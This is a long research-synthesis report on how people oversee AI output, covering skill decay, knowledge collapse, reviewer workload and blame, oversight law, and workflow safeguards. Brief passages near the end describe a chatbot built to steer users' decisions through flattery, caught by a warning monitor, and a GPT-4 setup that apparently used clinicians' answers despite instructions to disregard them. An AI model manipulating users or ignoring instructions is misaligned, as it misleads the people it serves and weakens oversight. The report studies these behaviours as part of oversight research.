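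Hamsa Bastani and colleagues' 2025 paper, "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning", describes a larger experiment in which nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils practised mathematics. Some used a standard chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest had only their usual books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

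| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that withheld answers | 127% higher | About the same |

A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought that both groups were learning well. The tutor largely prevented the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who studied without AI, despite their large gain in practice. Withholding answers may not be the only reason the tutor did less harm, because it also had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. The pupils were learning school mathematics over a few sessions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to adults at work.

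Entry-level staff often learn from the routine tasks that AI does best. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls this the skill pipeline problem. Junior programmers used to start with simple features and bug fixes, and some of them became the senior programmers who now review AI's code. If employers hire fewer juniors, or juniors learn less, the shortage of skilled senior programmers will not appear for years. The paper estimates that a programmer who learned poorly in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030–2035.

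Some workers say AI has helped them learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. But people who can do new work with AI may not be able to do it alone, and the survey did not test what respondents could do without help.

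### A loop between skill and checking

If checking maintains the skill to check, a person who stops may find it harder and less worthwhile to start again. The earlier condition for a worthwhile check, edL > k, can illustrate this. Dividing by eL (the error rate times the loss from an uncaught error) gives d, the skill the analyst needs for a check to be worth its cost k:

d > k/(eL)

The numbers in this example are invented. With L = 100k and an error rate of 4%, checking is worthwhile once the analyst can catch more than 25% of errors. To separate skill from trust, suppose the analyst knows the error rate exactly. Each month, the share of errors they can catch, d, moves a tenth of the way towards 0.6 if they check regularly, or towards 0.1 if they don't.

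The same agent and the same work can produce two situations that sustain themselves. A skilled analyst with d = 0.6 finds checking worthwhile, which keeps the skill at 0.6, while a new analyst with d = 0.1 finds it a waste of time and never improves.

A long enough interruption can turn an analyst who checks drafts into one who doesn't, or the reverse. If other work keeps the skilled analyst from checking for 12 months, d falls to about 0.24, and checking no longer seems worth resuming. Four months of required checking would raise the new analyst's d to about 0.27, enough that the analyst would choose to continue. During those months, each check would be worth, on average, about a third less than the effort it takes, but at full skill it would be worth 2.4 times the effort. An analyst who considers only the next draft will not start checking, so an employer may have to require it.

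A more reliable agent raises the level of skill at which checking pays.

| Agent's error rate | Skill needed for a check to pay | What the analyst ends up doing |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.08 | Checks, whatever their initial skill |
| 4% | 0.25 | Checks only if skill starts above 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.50 | Checks only if skill starts above 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 2.00 | Stops checking |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the required skill is 2, so the analyst would have to catch 200% of the errors for checking to be worthwhile. This is impossible, so there is no longer a stable state in which people check.

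This can be harmless, or even an improvement. With the 4% agent and a skilled analyst, checking costs k per draft and missed errors cost another 1.6k on average, for a total of 2.6k. With the 0.5% agent and no checking, the total is 0.5k. If the error rate stays that low and no error costs much more than 100k, leaving the drafts unchecked is warranted deference, and the lost skill is no longer needed for this task.

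Losing the skill stops being harmless when an occasional draft matters far more than the rest. Suppose lives depend on the clinic, so that an error in one draft would mean a loss of 1,000k. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking that draft is worthwhile for anyone with d above 0.2. That includes the analyst who kept up the skill, but not the one whose d has fallen to 0.1. Bainbridge's argument applies here because checking the routine drafts, though not worthwhile in itself, provided the practice needed to check the important one.

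The agent's error rate may also rise again, for instance after a software update or a change in how clinics keep records. If it returns to 4% after more than a year, the analyst will no longer be skilled enough for checking to be worthwhile. And if the 0.5% was only the developer's estimate, someone has to be able to find out if it is wrong.

The model probably overestimates how well checking a reliable agent maintains skill. Bainbridge pointed out that knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback, and an analyst who finds an error once in several hundred checks gets little feedback. Working out some findings from the raw records might teach the analyst more than reading finished drafts.

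### What happens to shared knowledge

In deciding whether to check, the analyst also overlooks the benefit to colleagues. Someone who investigates why one clinic's figures look strange may discover a flaw in the records that affects every clinic and tell the rest of the department. If the agent answers each question separately, the analyst may have no reason to investigate, and colleagues won't hear about the flaw.

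Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this problem for a whole community. Their central assumptions are:

- Good decisions need both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of the particular case. Each makes the other more valuable.
- A person's effort to learn produces both kinds at once, but people ignore the benefit to others when they decide how hard to try.
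- AI supplies advice about the particular case, so people have less reason to make the effort.

Each person decides better with the AI's help, at least at first. But as people try less, they add less to general knowledge, which makes the remaining effort less rewarding. If people reduce their effort enough in response to AI and its advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Below that level of accuracy, a community can settle into either of two states, one rich in general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI makes it easier to fall into the state with none and can eliminate the knowledge-rich state, much as the 0.5% error rate eliminated skilled checking.

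Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the central mechanism to one equation:

next year's knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year, and λ is how much knowledge a unit of effort adds. Knowledge settles at λ × effort/δ. If 10% goes out of date each year and effort adds 8 units a year, the community's knowledge settles at 80 units. If AI halves the effort, knowledge falls towards 40, and it falls further if people make even less effort as knowledge declines.

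In the original model, making AI more accurate beyond some point can therefore leave society worse off. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a possible policy of banning AI agents until shared knowledge recovers and then capping their accuracy. A less drastic remedy is to improve how people pool what they learn, which in the model always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely. The health authority might do this by recording what each investigation found so that other analysts can use it.

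The result depends heavily on how much people cut their effort when AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate this. Professional norms, curiosity or a legal duty could keep people learning. People could also spend the time they save on harder problems and add more to shared knowledge than before.

Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company sites. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

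The basic model also assumes that AI does not create general knowledge, although it can now solve major open problems in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. If AI can partly replace human learning, some general knowledge survives the collapse, but the other conclusions still hold unless AI can replace human learning completely. The model describes a harm that an employer could easily overlook, but estimating how likely collapse is would require a measure of how people's effort responds.

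### Skills the interpreter still needs

People have abandoned many skills without much harm. Most analysts can't calculate a regression by hand and rarely need to. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish doctors may have been reallocating their skills. If AI reliably points out polyps, doctors can spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and choosing what to do next. The study did not measure whether they did this.

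Van de Sande and colleagues accept that some abilities must survive for use when the AI is missing, working badly or misleading. An analyst who interprets an agent's findings can probably do without remembering programming syntax or formatting charts by hand. The analyst still needs to:

- know how clinics produce their records, and which results would be implausible
- choose a check that could expose a particular error, and understand its result
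- recognise where another reasonable choice would change the finding
- explain what the finding means for patients and the budget
- either redo the essential analysis without the agent or recognise that someone else must.

But people may develop these abilities by doing work they no longer need to do, such as cleaning the records. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who used AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging, which they would need even if they never wrote code themselves again. An employer therefore has to ask both whether people still need a skill and whether practising it taught them something else they need.

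Repeated tests with the AI switched off can measure some of this loss. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes calculating drift as the change in people's performance divided by the time between tests. If an analyst catches 60% of planted errors one January and 45% the next, the drift is −15 percentage points a year. The choice of test matters, because getting worse at writing code by hand might be harmless, but getting worse at finding merged clinics would do harm. Scheduled practice without AI could then focus on the skills people still need.

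Preserving skill may not be enough, however. In a computer simulation by Di Santi and Florida, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two, even when the person lost no skill. The pair did better only after the researchers changed the model so that the person's ability contributed to the joint result. Likewise, an analyst who could find the merged clinics will not improve the authority's decisions if the job is to sign a draft before there is time to open the records.

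## Workload, incentives and legal duties in organisations

Even an analyst who has kept the skill to check an agent's work needs time to use it, and the employer largely decides how much time there is. Suppose the analyst has 30 hours a week to review three reports, which allows ten hours for each. If the agent raises output to 30 reports a week and the analyst's hours stay fixed, there is only one hour for each, however alert, sceptical or experienced the analyst is.

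### More reports in the same hours

Suppose the agent gets 4% of reports wrong. Suppose also that a four-hour check of the records catches half of all errors, including ones like the merged clinics, and that a quicker check catches none. With three reports a week, the analyst can check them all, and 2% of the reports that reach the board are wrong. With 30 a week, the analyst has time to check only seven or eight, so 3.5% are wrong. Since there are also ten times as many reports, the number of wrong ones rises from about three a year to about 55.

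A more accurate agent could make up for the less thorough checking. If its error rate fell from 4% to 2.3%, the share of wrong reports would return to 2%. The agent also does work that the analyst used to do, which frees hours for review. The health authority could keep producing three reports a week and have the analyst check them more thoroughly than before. The harm arises only when an organisation uses most of the gain to increase output.

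In a survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that people who used Claude reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more. They also said that they would otherwise have left undone 27% of the work they did with Claude. These are people's own estimates, and Anthropic's staff are hardly typical, but one would expect people to produce more when the work takes less effort.

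### Where the work piles up

A scientific finding has to pass through several stages, and AI speeds up some more than others. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into more research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

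Checking therefore uses up a noticeable part of the gain, though no more than a quarter of it for just over half of the scientists surveyed. The later stages also include physical experiments and data collection, which would be slow even if every AI output were correct. The survey is therefore better evidence that the bottleneck moves than that it moves to human review. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

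*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. The academics followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. They may also have checked some of the other answers outside the chat.

A randomised trial measured finished work more directly. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, these 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

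The trial does not show that the extra projects were stuck waiting for someone to check them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, points out that six months is short for academic publishing and suggests that choosing questions, getting data and writing may be what holds projects up. The estimated effect on papers was a rise of 3.5%, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 6.4% to a rise of 14.5%, so papers may have kept pace with projects. Among the scientists with Claude Code, 39% used AI for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes in method, compared with 28% of the control group. Some of the additional AI work was therefore checking.

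Review of research code is a clearer case of scarcity. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, cite an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals that found substantive coding errors in 26, although 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible. At the World Bank, where the three work, colleagues used to review one another's code with checklists. About 15 people took part each quarter, and finding the time was one of the main obstacles.

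Their team has since turned the checklists into instructions for an AI agent, which runs more than 60 checks and leaves analytical choices, such as defining the sample, to the researcher. This partly solves the volume problem, because AI review can grow as fast as AI output. In a small test package, the agent flagged all three errors the team had planted. But the test was mild, with only three errors, all of a kind the checklist anticipates. The agent also does not run the code or look at the data, so it could easily miss merged clinic records.

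### Decisions that people made in name

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups. The program used a simple scoring formula rather than AI, but as in much AI-assisted work, it proposed an answer and a person, here a counsellor, could change it. About one in three people were put in the third group, which shut them out of most forms of help, and they had no right of appeal.

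*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the group in 0.58% of cases. Later figures were higher but still below 4%. About half of the counsellors had never changed one.

It seems unlikely that the override rate was low because the program was good, since many of the people using it did not think it was. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of local job centres told a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

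Workload is a better explanation. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. To change someone's group, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the program displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned a change.

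However, the override rate understates the counsellors' influence. They filled in 16 of the 24 answers that went into the score, choosing from fixed lists that often didn't fit. Homelessness was missing from the list of obstacles to work, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills", depending on what she thought an employer would object to. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe counsellors making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third group whatever the score. Counsellors were using their judgement when they entered the answers rather than when they reviewed the result, and the unemployed person could neither see nor correct it. After a 2018 ruling by Poland's constitutional court, which concerned data protection rather than the quality of the decisions, the government decided to scrap the system by the end of 2019.

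Reports about Cigna, a large US health insurer, describe an even smaller role for human judgement. Its PxDx software checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the company's list of those that make a given test or procedure necessary. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs a denial. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal documents showing that over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

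Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, roughly as much as the tests in question, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. As well as speeding up existing reviews, the software therefore made it worthwhile to refuse claims that no doctor would previously have looked at, and the number of doctors did not have to grow with the number of refusals.

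The counts and times come from the company's own records, but their meaning is in dispute. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed denials in batches without opening patient files, which Cigna called incorrect. Cigna (2023) says that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, that it speeds up payments to doctors, and that it denies nobody care because it operates after treatment. The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which two members of Cigna's plans allege that the process breaks California's rules on reviewing claims. Those are allegations, but nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. If the former doctors are right, automation bias does not explain the denials, because the company had not asked them for a judgement that the software could bias.

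In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, the judges acknowledged that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT in preparing the rulings, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review.

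These facts are better established than the claims about how Cigna's doctors worked, because the judges admitted them. The errors were found because the rulings were public and the lawyers had a strong interest in reading them closely. By contrast, unemployed people in Poland could not see which answers a counsellor had ticked.

### Who gets the blame

A person who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong has to explain why they thought they knew better. A person who follows it and turns out to be wrong can say that they followed the system. A small model shows how much this can matter. Let π be the chance, in the person's own view, that the AI is wrong in a particular case. Following it and being wrong brings blame F, overriding it and being wrong brings blame V, and every override costs effort c, such as writing a justification. Overriding is in the person's interest only if

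π > (V + c)/(V + F)

If mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances attract equal blame, and overriding requires no paperwork, a worker who wants to avoid blame will override the AI when they are more than 50% sure it is wrong. That threshold suits an employer who minds both kinds of error equally. If a mistaken override attracts four times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, the threshold rises to 80%. If writing the justification for an override is also half as unpleasant as being blamed for following the AI, it rises to 90%. A counsellor who is 75% sure that the program has put someone in the wrong group will then leave them there.

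This counsellor does not overtrust the program, so the behaviour is not automation bias in the strict sense, and training people to recognise bias would not change it. World Economic Forum contributor Tony Bader argues that oversight becomes a formality when managers must defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation. Recording overrides can still help show where the AI goes wrong. The problem in Poland was that only disagreement required written justification.

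Law may add to the imbalance. In "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in fictional cases where treatment had harmed a patient. Accepting an AI's advice to give standard care protected a doctor, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care gave no similar protection. Doctors who accepted advice to give unusual care still ran a risk. The study did not examine court rulings.

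Pay that rewards speed can also encourage reviewers to agree with the software. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleges that a dashboard logged how long doctors took over their reviews and that speed counted towards raises and bonuses. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Cigna says it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. The dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. Day recalled colleagues complaining that they could not do the job well in that time. Even a speed target that does not mention the software gives reviewers a reason to agree with it if, for example, agreeing takes one minute and disagreeing takes ten.

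### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Requiring a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions may protect the organisation more than the public. Ben Green makes this argument in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), which examines 41 such policies. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. By promising a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies also make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who had the final say.

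In Poland, that official would have been a counsellor with 234 clients and five minutes for each interview. The counsellor had not designed the formula, set the caseload or decided that the third group would get so little help. Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan.

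Defenders of oversight rules can accept most of Green's evidence. In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that a person can have in an automated process. Besides correcting errors, a person can give reasons, slow the process down or treat somebody with dignity. The three professors agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what the person is for, but they propose regulating the person and the machine as one system. Johann Laux, writing about the EU's AI Act in 2023, similarly proposes building distrust of the overseers into the rules, so that somebody reviews their work as well.

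Dropping the review requirement would also leave the faulty algorithm in place, and it would remove an enforceable rule. The complaint against Cigna relies on the doctors' duty to review claims properly. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only a person's presence, and weaker against rules that specify what the person must do and let an outsider check whether they did it. Even under the second kind of rule, enforcement may come years after the decision. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal of one patient's $350 blood test seven months after the test, and a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

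### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an employer cannot avoid the rule by having somebody routinely approve the machine's results without any real influence on them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

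The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after the agency gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would say that it had decided nothing.

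This test depends on how much the lender relies on the score in practice, so a formal right to depart from it is not enough. That comes close to asking who has real authority. The court gave no percentage, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The test makes no exception for warranted deference. A lender that follows the score in nearly every case is still letting it decide, even if the scoring is excellent, and the applicant may still want to contest it.

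Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

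These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14 would secure overseers' ability to decide, but it would not show whether they used it. The experiments with pilots and with AI-trained physicians suggest that awareness of the bias is weak protection. The Act sets no minimum time per decision, although an overseer with 15 seconds for each case would hardly have the necessary support. It is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

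California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to decide for a health insurer whether care is medically necessary. An AI, an algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds, so the ban applies even to software too simple to count as AI. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would not have considered 50 clinical histories, so this law comes closest to describing the work that makes a decision human. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 adds that the medical director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

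Neither state law sets a minimum review time, and an insurer could appear to comply by having doctors tick a box saying they had read the patient's history. To check whether doctors had done so, regulators would need logs of which files they opened and for how long, like the records that revealed the 1.2-second figure.

The report on the follow-up clinic would probably not be covered by any of these laws, even if the health authority were in California or the EU. They protect individuals from decisions about their own loan, benefit or treatment, and closing a clinic is not a decision about any one patient, even though it affects thousands. The authority would have to decide for itself how many reports an analyst can review in a week and what the analyst must look at before signing.

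## Workflows that protect independent judgement

An analyst with enough time for each report may still use that time badly, but the health authority can influence how well they use it. It could ask the analyst to estimate the clinic's effect before opening the agent's draft, attach a warning to drafts that are likely to be wrong, or send the analyst only the drafts for which the agent's confidence is low. Some measures of this kind make people form their own view, some make checking easier or better targeted, and some try to keep people alert and skilled over months.

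Any of these workflows can fail by making people warier of every finding, so that they override a larger share of the right findings (f in the earlier formula) as well as a larger share of the wrong ones (d).

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing targets the first step of automation bias, when people are given a finished answer and no longer need to look for one. Most research on it in AI goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. The study asked 199 participants to make photographed meals lower in carbohydrates by picking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choosing a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

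| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people working alone still did much better on those meals. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its bad advice.

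Forcing also made the system seem more complex, and it mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among them, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals to tolerate this friction when the stakes are high, but says people doing routine work typically abandon systems that require it.

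Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed. Another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

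People who answered questions about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who answered "what if" questions about changes, but neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions. The paper's two analyses conflict. In the raw averages, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to prefer questions about assumptions to no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though people who answered them did worse than the assumptions group in the raw comparison, so an employer should not choose a procedure by asking staff which one they like.

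Questions about assumptions may be more useful for judgement calls. An analyst who has to list what the agent assumed would find the 30-day cut-off for readmissions, which no search for errors would reveal. Ghosh and colleagues tested only errors, so this is a guess.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example through flattery. When a separate monitor warned people at the moment of steering, the share of decisions that followed the chatbot's steering fell from 71.7% to 53.7%. Another group also had to write a reply to each warning, and its decisions did not differ reliably from those of people who received no warnings. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. One untested explanation is that writing the reply used up attention people needed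 to judge the chatbot's message.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's ensures that a person has one, but gives them no new reason to keep it when the AI disagrees. That may be why it failed to protect the doctors' judgement in the heart-sound experiment. Shaw and Nave's participants got better at telling good advice from bad when they were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback, conditions that few offices can provide.

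### Who gives an opinion first

A trial with doctors compared asking for the person's answer before and after showing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US clinicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. They set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first and could revise after seeing the analysis.

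Scores rose to 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (uncertainty range 1.1 to 16).

This is weak evidence against answering first as a safeguard. The AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for unaided clinicians, and its advice contained no planted errors. Under those conditions, a procedure that brings people closer to the AI's answers will usually raise their scores. Answering first may protect people from an inaccurate AI but also limit how much they benefit from an accurate one.

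The clinicians who answered first also influenced the AI, because they pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model seems to have used the clinicians' answers even when it was instructed to disregard them. A health authority that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the agent finish its analysis before it receives the analyst's estimate.

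Answering first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI, which is useful whether or not answering first improves decisions. Everett and colleagues could see that after the AI's second opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An employer that had such records and knew the right answers for at least some cases could measure how much weight people give the AI and whether they are right to change their minds. In the study, answering first took only about a minute longer per case (11½ minutes instead of 10½), and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions.

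Teams also have to choose whether to discuss a problem before or after seeing the AI's advice. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave master's students 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them (68%). Some teams of four discussed each puzzle before seeing the advice, and others saw it first. Teams that discussed first relied less on the AI and got 75% of the puzzles right, compared with 79% for teams that saw the advice first. Students working individually with the AI got 69%.

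The comparison between the two kinds of team is shaky. There were only six teams, and those that talked first started out weaker, with 50% of their initial answers right compared with 58% for the others. They also had one minute to consider the AI's advice, while the others had two. The more useful result may be that discussion helped before any advice arrived. In the teams that talked first, discussion cut errors by 16%, and the AI's advice then cut the remaining errors by 41%. A department that replaces a colleague's second opinion with an agent's could therefore lose the gain from discussion.

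### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations are supposed to help at the next step, when someone must decide whether an answer is correct. In the earlier condition for a worthwhile check, edL > k, a good explanation lowers k, the effort of checking. A link to the two clinics' records that the agent merged would do this, but a fluent paragraph about why follow-up clinics reduce readmissions would not, and it could make a false finding more convincing.

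In an early study, "Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which lowered both f and d in the formula. People working with the AI did no better with explanations than without them.

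*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, argued in 2023 that over-reliance isn't inevitable, because people weigh up whether an explanation is worth engaging with. The researchers tested this with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze. When reading the explanation took as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to read it.

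The two results are compatible, because an explanation of why a review sounds positive saves little effort over reading the review itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a later experiment, varied how finely the AI broke down its advice and whether it explained the advice in ordinary language. These variations changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Overall, people overrode the advice 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The 2024 review of 106 experiments also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

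Explanations may help more when combined with a procedure that makes people use them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. A sensible test of an explanation is how long an analyst takes to catch a wrong finding with it. Testing whether it makes the draft easier to understand could favour the persuasive paragraph about readmissions, even if its finding is wrong.

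### Warnings about reliability

A warning is meant to correct the error rate that people expect from an AI, and its wording can matter even when the information is the same. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which people classified images of tissue from fictional patients, with help from a fictional AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others that it was correct 80% of the time. Those who were told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes in a second round of 25 images, which they classified without it.

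A general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up. But in the third experiment, people who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. Most people could do the task well unaided, so they would have been better off without this AI. From an overall error rate, like the 96% accuracy advertised in the heart-sound experiment, an analyst can tell that some drafts are wrong but not which ones to open.

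In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had trained in using AI. Half saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

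In a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different families rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour of a traffic-light signal. According to the registration, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

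Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the quality of their reasoning (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, similar errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have prevented a substantial part of the harm, although the two trials used different models and comparison groups. This is one of the more encouraging results for these measures because it comes from professionals using a fairly recent AI, and the warnings took hardly any of their time.

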